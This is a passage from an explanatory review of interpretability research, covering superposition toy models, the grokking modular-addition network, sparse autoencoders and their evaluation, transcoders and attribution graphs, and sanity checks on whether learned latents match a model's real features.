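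When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, meaning they represented more than one feature, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic. Between those two levels, the same network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the single-feature ones mostly represented the most important features. Real networks also contain both kinds.

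One trick these networks used shows how computing in superposition can work. A neuron takes in the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight −½, then feeds the two outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's value is ½. The second output correctly gets 1, and the first gets an error of only ¼. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets 4 instead of zero. Another neuron then pushes the second output down whenever the first feature is positive, and the final ReLU removes anything below zero.

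This shows that some computation in superposition is possible. But each output here depends on only one feature, while a language model constantly combines features. The researchers themselves also asked whether absolute value was a representative task.

Computing also brings back the problem of the 25 connections. When features overlap, some of the weights between them are side effects of the overlap and serve no useful function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue in explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example. A complete list of a model's features would therefore still leave much of its computation unexplained.

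### A network that adds on a clock

The other famous toy result is about computation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

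The network had learned to add by rotation, as on a clock, where three hours after ten is one. It represents a number *a* as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of *a* and *b* to get the coordinates of the sum, as in the school formula

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

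(there is a matching formula for the sine). The last step gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle isn't precise enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first circle alone, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

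The team tested this explanation in several ways. The predicted cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons fitted simple formulas with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the network's error by only 3%. Keeping only the ten directions that the explanation requires, a sine and a cosine for each circle, halved the error on the task. Removing those directions instead made the network perform worse than random guessing.

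These interventions are better evidence than a good fit, because the formulas for one method can also fit the outputs of another fairly well. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a similar network with fixed attention uses a different method for the same task. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction, which fails when the points are nearly opposite each other. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the clock formulas still account for 81% of the variation in artificial outputs built from this "pizza" method.

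Two networks can therefore solve the same simple task differently, so an explanation of one may not apply to the next. This may be less of a problem than it seemed, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clock and pizza as two versions of one more abstract method. In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common.

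Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but they showed what went into the MLP layer and what came out without explaining how the neurons turned one into the other. Explaining that one layer took almost two years and a separate paper, even though the network was among the best understood in the field. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gave the explanation for the pizza networks. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the cosine that the network needs.

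Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five circles during training. They found that the new method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Developers might one day use a similar measure to detect that a large model is about to gain a dangerous ability. But the team could build this measure only because they already knew the finished algorithm, and even then they could not use it to predict when accuracy would jump.

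Some of this has carried over to a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, handles questions about months, days and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition uses 28 neurons, with periodic patterns like those in the toy network. However, Llama takes two steps to find the remainder, while the toy network takes one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that these neurons are all in one layer and also do ordinary arithmetic. This is evidence against the strongest version of the transfer claim, though arithmetic is an unusually favourable case because researchers know in advance what a correct method has to do.

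Researchers can look for the right kind of pattern and still miss it. Earlier researchers looked for a few key frequencies in networks that had learned multiplication with remainders, but the networks seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how those researchers ordered the numbers. Ordering them by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, reveals a clock again.

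### What the researchers assumed

The modular-addition network is not an example of superposition, though the two are sometimes mentioned together. Its method needs ten directions, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions, so they don't have to overlap. The network also represents each of the 113 numbers by its position on several circles, rather than giving each number its own direction. It uses these circles to add.

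*Toy Models of Superposition* defined its features in advance. Its data consisted of separate items that were usually absent, and in most experiments each item occurred independently of the others. The formula *h* = *Wx* also forced the network to store every feature along a straight line. The experiments show that ordinary training produces superposition under these conditions. They can't show that language consists of such items or that language models store them this way.

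Elhage and colleagues gave other reasons to expect models to represent features along straight lines. In earlier language systems, researchers had found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Another reason is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up information along a line in a single step.

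They also described a possible alternative. A network could pack two numbers into one by keeping the first digit of 0.37 and writing 0.52 after it, which gives 0.352. No single direction would then represent the second number. They thought networks would rarely do this, because packing and unpacking takes extra neurons and is probably difficult to learn. Their reasoning is plausible, but for large models they called it "just intuition".

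Even the word "feature" had no settled meaning. The researchers had in mind a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition doesn't help much with features seen only in superposition, since nobody has the larger network to check.

### From the toy to the language model

The toy model predicts polysemantic neurons, and real networks have them. Elhage and colleagues listed other similarities. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect more abstract and presumably rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that layer has to distinguish many rare cases, such as the English "die" and the German "die".

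These similarities make superposition in language models more likely, but they don't establish it. The researchers already knew about polysemantic neurons and built the toy model to explain them. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. For example, if a layer with two neurons stores two features along the diagonals between the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has no more features than dimensions.

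A better argument for superposition is based on counting. Language models store facts about many people, presumably more people than they have neurons, so they can't have a neuron for each. But this establishes superposition only if each person is a separate feature. A model might instead represent people as combinations of shared properties, much as the addition network represents 113 numbers with five circles.

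The researchers expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the geometry. They wrote in the paper's introduction that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

*Toy Models of Superposition* nevertheless proposed a research program, mainly for safety. If superposition is what makes neurons unreadable, then a method that recovers the underlying features would let researchers list everything a model represents and look for dangers that nobody had thought to test for. The paper called this enumerative safety. Because any model that understands people needs a feature for deception, the hope was to show that such features play no part in certain circuits.

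The paper describes three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. Removing superposition from the toy models was easy but increased their error, and the researchers expected the loss in performance to be large for a language model. Finding the directions afterwards does not affect the model's performance. It requires searching for many directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few, a problem known as sparse coding. The researchers warned that this could involve data on millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and that nobody would know how many directions to look for.

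The evidence for the selection claim is mixed. "Toy Models of Superposition" used toy models partly because only there could the true features be known, which fits the streetlight effect. But the paper also named sparse coding at scale as the next step, explained how it would be useful, and said which results might not hold once it was done. Anthropic took that step in 2023 with SAEs. An SAE returns a list of directions whether or not the model stores separate features, so a long list of plausible-looking latents would not be enough to confirm the theory behind SAEs.

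## Sparse autoencoders: how they work and how they were scaled up

Before Anthropic's researchers settled on SAEs, they tried to train language models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that they gave up because single neurons still responded to unrelated things, even in models that ruled out superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time.

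A model with one neuron, which is either on or off, shows why. Suppose each input has one of four equally common features, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for the first feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, but for the other features it can only give the three remaining tokens equal probability. Its average loss is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two features, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features.

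So the team went back to ordinary models and looked for the overlapping directions after training. Researchers in vision and image processing had used sparse coding since the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods but chose the SAE, a simpler approximation, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that stronger methods might recover information that the language model can't access. An SAE has almost the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

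### From an activation to a short list

The first step is to run the language model on a lot of text and record the activation vector *x* at one place in the network for every token. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The SAE then turns each *x* into a list *f* with one entry per latent:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\bigr)$$

The vector $b_d$ holds roughly what all the activations have in common. Each row of $W_e$ takes a weighted sum of what remains, much like a linear probe that nobody has given any labels. The offset $b_e$ raises or lowers these readings, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the list:

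$$\hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's entry in *f*, adds up the results and puts $b_d$ back. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of *f*, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. The columns of $W_d$ usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the second term by shrinking *f* and lengthening the columns to match, without changing the reconstruction or making *f* any sparser.

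The list *f* is normally much longer than *x*. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, a dictionary with only one entry per dimension can't give each feature its own entry. But a longer dictionary allows infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum. Superposition works only when few features are active at once, which suggests that the right sum has few terms.

In a small invented example, the activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, whose directions form the triangle from the toy models: [1, 0] for "cat", [−0.5, 0.87] for "money" and [−0.5, −0.87] for "rain". The rows of $W_e$ are the same three directions, $b_d$ is [1, 1], and $b_e$ is zero for now. For the activation [3, 1], the encoder subtracts $b_d$ to get [2, 0]. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1, so *f* is [2, 0, 0]. The decoder returns [1, 1] + 2 × [1, 0] = [3, 1], the original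 activation.

However, the lists [3, 1, 1] and [4, 2, 2] also decode to [3, 1], because the three directions add up to zero. The reconstruction error is therefore the same for all three lists. The penalty differs, because their entries add up to 2, 5 and 8. It is lowest for [2, 0, 0], which uses "cat" alone instead of a mixture of cats, money and rain.

The penalty also makes reconstructions less accurate. With λ = 1, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. If training lowers the offset for "cat" to −0.5, the latent's value drops to 1.5 and the decoder returns [2.5, 1]. This is slightly wrong, but the loss falls to 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. In general, if a latent is active on its own and its correct value is *a*, the loss is lowest at *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. A large λ therefore gives short lists of active latents that leave out everything faint, while a small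 λ gives accurate reconstructions with many active latents.

Nobody knows the right value of λ. When Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

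The encoder can also make mistakes. Suppose a text is about cats and money, and the activation minus $b_d$ is 2 × "cat" + 1 × "money", or [1.5, 0.87]. The readings are 1.5 for "cat" and zero for "money", because the two directions overlap and the cat part cancels the money part. Real activations have far more dimensions, so the overlaps are smaller, but the encoder still computes its readings in a single pass. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats this error as separate from those caused by poor training data or a badly chosen penalty. A slower method that searches for the best list of readings for each activation can do better.

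### Giving a latent a name

Training produces thousands or millions of directions, labeled only by number. To name one, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what the texts have in common. For large dictionaries, they have a language model do this.

Cunningham and colleagues scored a latent's interpretability with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They measured the latent's activation on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations. GPT-4 then suggested a description of the latent, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

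Scores varied widely among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. A latent for the number 5 (and, more weakly, personal names) scored 0.57, one for the letter W scored 0.55, one for parts of names scored 0.33, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The fifth, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was misleading. On average, latents in the early layers scored far better than neurons or random directions, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

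A label can fit the examples that activate a latent most strongly and fail on others. Bricken and colleagues tested this on a latent for Arabic script, which is convenient because a computer can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. The Arabic share was 98% among strong activations and 25% among the weakest. The latent also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different latent instead.

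Automated scores catch some of these errors better than others. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the earlier OpenAI work in which the description "stop" got a high score, although it was much too broad for something that responded to "don't stop" and "can't stop". In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3 Opus graded about a thousand activating examples per latent from 0 to 3 for how well they matched a label. For the latents the researchers picked out, strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. The researchers had no good large-scale way to check the reverse, whether a latent responds to all the text its label describes.

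Steering provides a different kind of check on a latent's label. An SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about what the model does with them afterwards. If turning up a latent changes the output as its label predicts, that is new evidence for the label.

One of the best examples, from the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, is a latent for errors in code. It responded to the variable name "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other faults. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have produced without the bug. These results would be hard to explain if the latent only tracked odd spellings.

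Steering with an SAE needs some care, because the SAE reproduces activations imperfectly. If a researcher edits the list and passes the decoded result to the model, the change in output could come from the edit or from everything the SAE failed to reproduce. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

$$x' = x + W_d(f'-f)$$

Here *f′* is the edited list. This leaves the reconstruction error in place, but the new activation may still be unlike anything the model normally computes. Templeton and colleagues often set latents to five or ten times the largest value they had seen, which makes such an unusual activation likely.

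Even a clean result doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. The survey describes a counterexample in which one part of a direction tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, while the other part affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction changes the answer through a route that the model wasn't using. Conversely, removing a latent that the model does use may have no effect if another route carries the same information.

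### Grading a dictionary without an answer key

Researchers can count how many of the true features an SAE has found in artificial data, but they have no list of true features for a language model. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single measure of whether an SAE was working. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the SAE and its output, but this didn't track which latents made sense to people. They ended up combining several checks, including looking at the latents themselves.

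Most later work relied on four measures:

- **Active latents:** the average number of entries in *f* that are not zero, which papers call L0. Fewer is better.
- **Reconstruction error:** usually given as a share of the variation in the activations.
- **Spliced-in loss:** how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activation.
- **Interpretability scores:** ratings of the latents by people or language models.

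These measures were sensible. If superposition is true and an SAE has found the model's features, then a few latents should be enough to reconstruct each token's activations accurately, the model should behave almost the same when it runs on the reconstruction, and people should be able to name the latents. The measures are also easy to compute for any dictionary, so researchers could compare two SAEs without first agreeing on what a feature is.

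But an SAE can score well without having found the right features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely long dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent per token, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

Splicing in the SAE is a stricter test than reconstruction, because a small error can matter a lot if it falls on something the model needs. The result still depends on the comparison. A common version gives 100% to a perfect SAE and 0% to one that replaces every activation with zeros:

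$$1-\frac{\text{loss with SAE}-\text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros}-\text{original loss}}$$

Setting the residual stream to zero ruins a language model, so even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on the measure that uses this baseline. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a language model that predicts text as badly as GPT-4 does with the SAE in place. This was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, a figure that gives a much better idea of how much the SAE missed.

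Interpretability scores have a different weakness. They can be high when the text has obvious patterns, regardless of what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores fail to separate trained transformers from random ones.

How many features an SAE recovers can depend heavily on how many latents it keeps, and nobody knows how to choose that number. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, the artificial data contained 128 known features. An SAE that kept the 20 largest latents recovered 98.4% of the features, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. A researcher would have no direct way to notice this difference in a real language model, because its features aren't known in advance.

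A good score on any of these measures is not yet evidence that an SAE is useful, because none of them involves a task that someone outside interpretability would want done, such as detecting harmful requests. This gives the selection claim some support, since researchers spent much of their effort improving numbers that were easy to compute. They were open about this, though. Gao and colleagues wrote that better reconstruction was not the end goal, tried several new measures, and left practical applications to future work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) said that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality, and listed tests on real tasks against fair baselines among the open problems.

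### Four repairs

Most new kinds of SAE were designed to improve reconstruction with the same number of active latents. The first problem addressed was shrinkage, which turned a 2 into a 1.5 in the example above. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) traced it to the penalty affecting both of the encoder's jobs. The penalty is needed when the encoder selects which latents are active, because it keeps the list short, but it only causes errors when the encoder estimates how strongly they are active.

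A gated SAE splits these jobs between two calculations and applies the penalty only to the first, the gate. In the example, the gate would mark "cat" as active, and the other calculation could return the full 2. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more computing power to train, so the ordinary SAEs had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

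The simpler TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the *k* largest readings, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. Without a penalty there is no shrinkage, and researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. But every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a comma or the key word in a difficult argument. A later version, BatchTopK, fixes the total across many tokens instead, so some can have more than others.

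JumpReLU SAEs also let the number vary. Rajamanoharan worked on these too, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, start from a weakness of the ordinary ReLU. A latent's reading is often slightly above zero when the feature is absent. Lowering the offset removes these false alarms but also reduces every correct reading. JumpReLU instead gives each latent a threshold θ:

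$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a reading of 0.3 becomes zero and a reading of 2 stays at 2. An ordinary ReLU with an offset of −0.5 would also turn the 0.3 into zero, but it would reduce the 2 to 1.5.

The loss for a JumpReLU SAE penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. Researchers had wanted to penalise this number all along, but it is hard to train on. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the loss on a given activation unchanged, so there is no useful gradient for adjusting the threshold. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, and the team estimated its slope from the latent values that fell close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as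 TopK SAEs.

Human ratings and automated scores differed little between the latents of these three kinds of SAE. The repairs gave better reconstructions for the same sparsity, but there is no sign that they made the latents easier to understand.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address a fault in the latents called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for animals and another for cats. Both should be active on a text about cats. But the SAE can use fewer active latents by building the animal direction into the cat latent and leaving the animal latent inactive. The animal latent then represents only animals other than cats.

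*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the remedy of training several nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest might contain only the first thousand latents, and it has to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If it has an animal latent but no cat latent, the animal latent has to respond to cats too. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs tend to be among the best at tasks such as removing a chosen concept, but separate training runs still don't reliably produce the same latents.

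### From a 512-neuron layer to GPT-4

The early experiments needed little compute. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. A typical run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They reported that their latents were more interpretable than the alternatives and let them locate the cause of one simple behaviour more precisely. They hoped their work was a step towards the enumerative safety that *Toy Models of Superposition* had proposed.

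The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the SAE's output replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October. Bricken and colleagues studied an even simpler language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and they focused on one with 4,096. Their main claim was that latents are much more likely than neurons to have a single meaning. For example, one latent responded to Arabic, but no neuron matched it; the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When they trained a second language model from a different random start, its SAE also had an Arabic latent, and the two latents'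 activations had a correlation of 0.91. This suggests the latent wasn't an accident of one training run, though both models were trained on the same text.

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper that Casper scored, tested whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

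The most famous latent responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they set the latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude started to describe itself as the bridge. Other latents responded to famous people, sarcasm, flattery, deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers warned against reading too much into the last few, because a model with a latent for lying isn't necessarily lying.

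"Scaling Monosemanticity" claimed that SAEs can find interpretable directions in a large model, and the evidence is good. Randomly chosen latents scored higher on interpretability than randomly chosen neurons, and for 82% of the latents checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3. The paper also said that its dictionary of latents was incomplete and that the team had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computation.

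Increasing the dictionary size also produced many dead latents, meaning latents that were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, which left about 12 million active.

OpenAI largely solved the problem of dead latents a month later. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the latents were dead. They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed. Reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents and computing power. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the curves fitted the data better when they included some error that would never go away. The researchers also conceded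 that many latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

Few people outside the companies could afford to train SAEs on this scale, or had access to the models. In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. It covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The project used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in 2025 and covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports.

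These numbers matter for the displacement claim because training SAEs took substantial computing power by 2024, and training probes takes a tiny fraction of that. But the releases also let many outside researchers, including skeptics, test SAEs for themselves.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but doesn't explain how a layer turned one set of activations into the next. A researcher could train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, but the computation between them would still pass through thousands of polysemantic neurons.

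A transcoder replaces the neurons. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it takes in what the MLP layer takes in and learns to produce what the layer puts out:

$$L=\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where $\hat y$ is the transcoder's output. Each of its latents has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct connection between a latent in one layer and a latent in a later layer is then just the dot product of the first one's decoder direction and the second one's encoder direction. If the product is 0.4 and the first latent has a value of 2, it adds 0.8 to the second one's reading. This makes it possible to trace a computation step by step without looking at any neurons.

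Crosscoders deal with repetition between layers. A feature can stay in the residual stream through many layers, and separate SAEs would learn it again at each one. A crosscoder has one dictionary for several layers and reconstructs all their activations from the same latents. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in October 2024. They also proposed using it to find latents that matter in only one of two models, such as a model before and after further training.

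In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers combined these ideas to make attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model arrived at a particular answer. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and added the transcoder's errors to the graph as separate nodes. With the attention patterns and errors fixed, each latent's direct contribution to a later one is a simple product, so a program can compute every connection and delete the weak ones.

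When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed latents for Dallas leading to latents for Texas, which together with latents for capitals led to "Austin". They then replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than turning up one latent and watching the topic change, because the graph predicted a specific intermediate step and the experiment confirmed it.

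The graphs don't explain why the attention layers attended to the tokens they did, and a large error item means that part of the computation is missing. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that attribution helps researchers choose which connections to test, but they still have to test them in the original model.

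## Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own concepts?

The Texas latents explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin only if they match something that Claude itself uses. Whether latents usually do is the most disputed question about SAEs, and people often mix it up with two others. Lamsiyah and colleagues keep them apart. An SAE recovers features if its latents match the ones the model stores. Latents are readable if people can describe them well enough to predict when they will be active. They are useful if they help with some task. (The survey also asks whether an explanation built from latents is faithful to the model's computation, which the Dallas experiment tested for one prompt.)

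A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A latent for legal citations may be easy to describe even if the model never treats legal citations as a single concept, and an SAE could recover a real feature that nobody can put into words. Most of the early evidence for SAEs was about readability, but the hope of listing everything a model represents depends on recovering the model's real features.

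### Artificial data with an answer key

The cleanest test of whether SAEs recover the true features uses artificial data, where those features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation, which is how the superposition hypothesis describes activations. They also set four kinds of SAE to match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

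Cosine similarity measured how closely the latents matched the true features. It is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

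In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Much of this gap arises because some features occur far more often than others. The most common 9% of features here account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct fairly well from them, and learning the rest improves the reconstruction little. But the rare features were the ones superposition was supposed to explain, and a feature for something dangerous could easily be one of them.

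The TopK result shows that recovery was possible, at least when features were equally common. It also shows that recovery depends heavily on choices that nobody can check in a real model, such as the kind of SAE and the number of latents it keeps.

The directions an SAE finds can depend on how the data is scaled. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, built data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, then stretched the space by up to a factor of 100 in some directions. This loses no information, but it makes an error along the most stretched direction count 10,000 times as much. SAEs trained on the stretched data had an average similarity of 0.50 to the true directions, compared with 0.84 when they undid the stretch before training. Applying the same correction to data that didn't need it lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.48, and nobody knows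 which correction a language model's activations need.

### Random directions and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, while keeping some of the SAEs' parameters at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, so only the encoder learned. Another froze the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or above.

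The soft-frozen SAEs performed about as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts, such as changing the country the model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns.

A limit of 0.8 still leaves the latents plenty of room to learn, which makes this result less damaging than it sounds. Adding 0.8 times the random starting direction to 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it gives a direction of length 1 that stays within the limit. A soft-frozen latent can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever feature training finds, while two random directions in Gemma's activation space rarely reach 0.1.

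The fully frozen SAEs better show how much chance alone can achieve, and they did worse on most measures. The share of variation that the JumpReLU SAE reproduced fell from 85% to 58% with a random decoder and to 60% with a random encoder. Editing scores for BatchTopK fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Still, about 30% of the latents with a random encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When a classifier could use only one latent to detect a concept, an SAE with a random decoder did as well as an ordinary one. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck.

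Korznikov and colleagues rightly call their findings a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. Training clearly improves an SAE, but a high score on one of these measures doesn't show that its latents are the model's features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a test in which the language model itself was random. The researchers took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. They had another language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then use each description to judge which words in other texts had activated the latent.

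For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. For small models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

Latents from random networks may score well because a word like "cat" still produces a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can find a direction for it. A latent for "cat" can therefore get an excellent score even if the network has learned nothing about cats. Consistent with this, latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while latents from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

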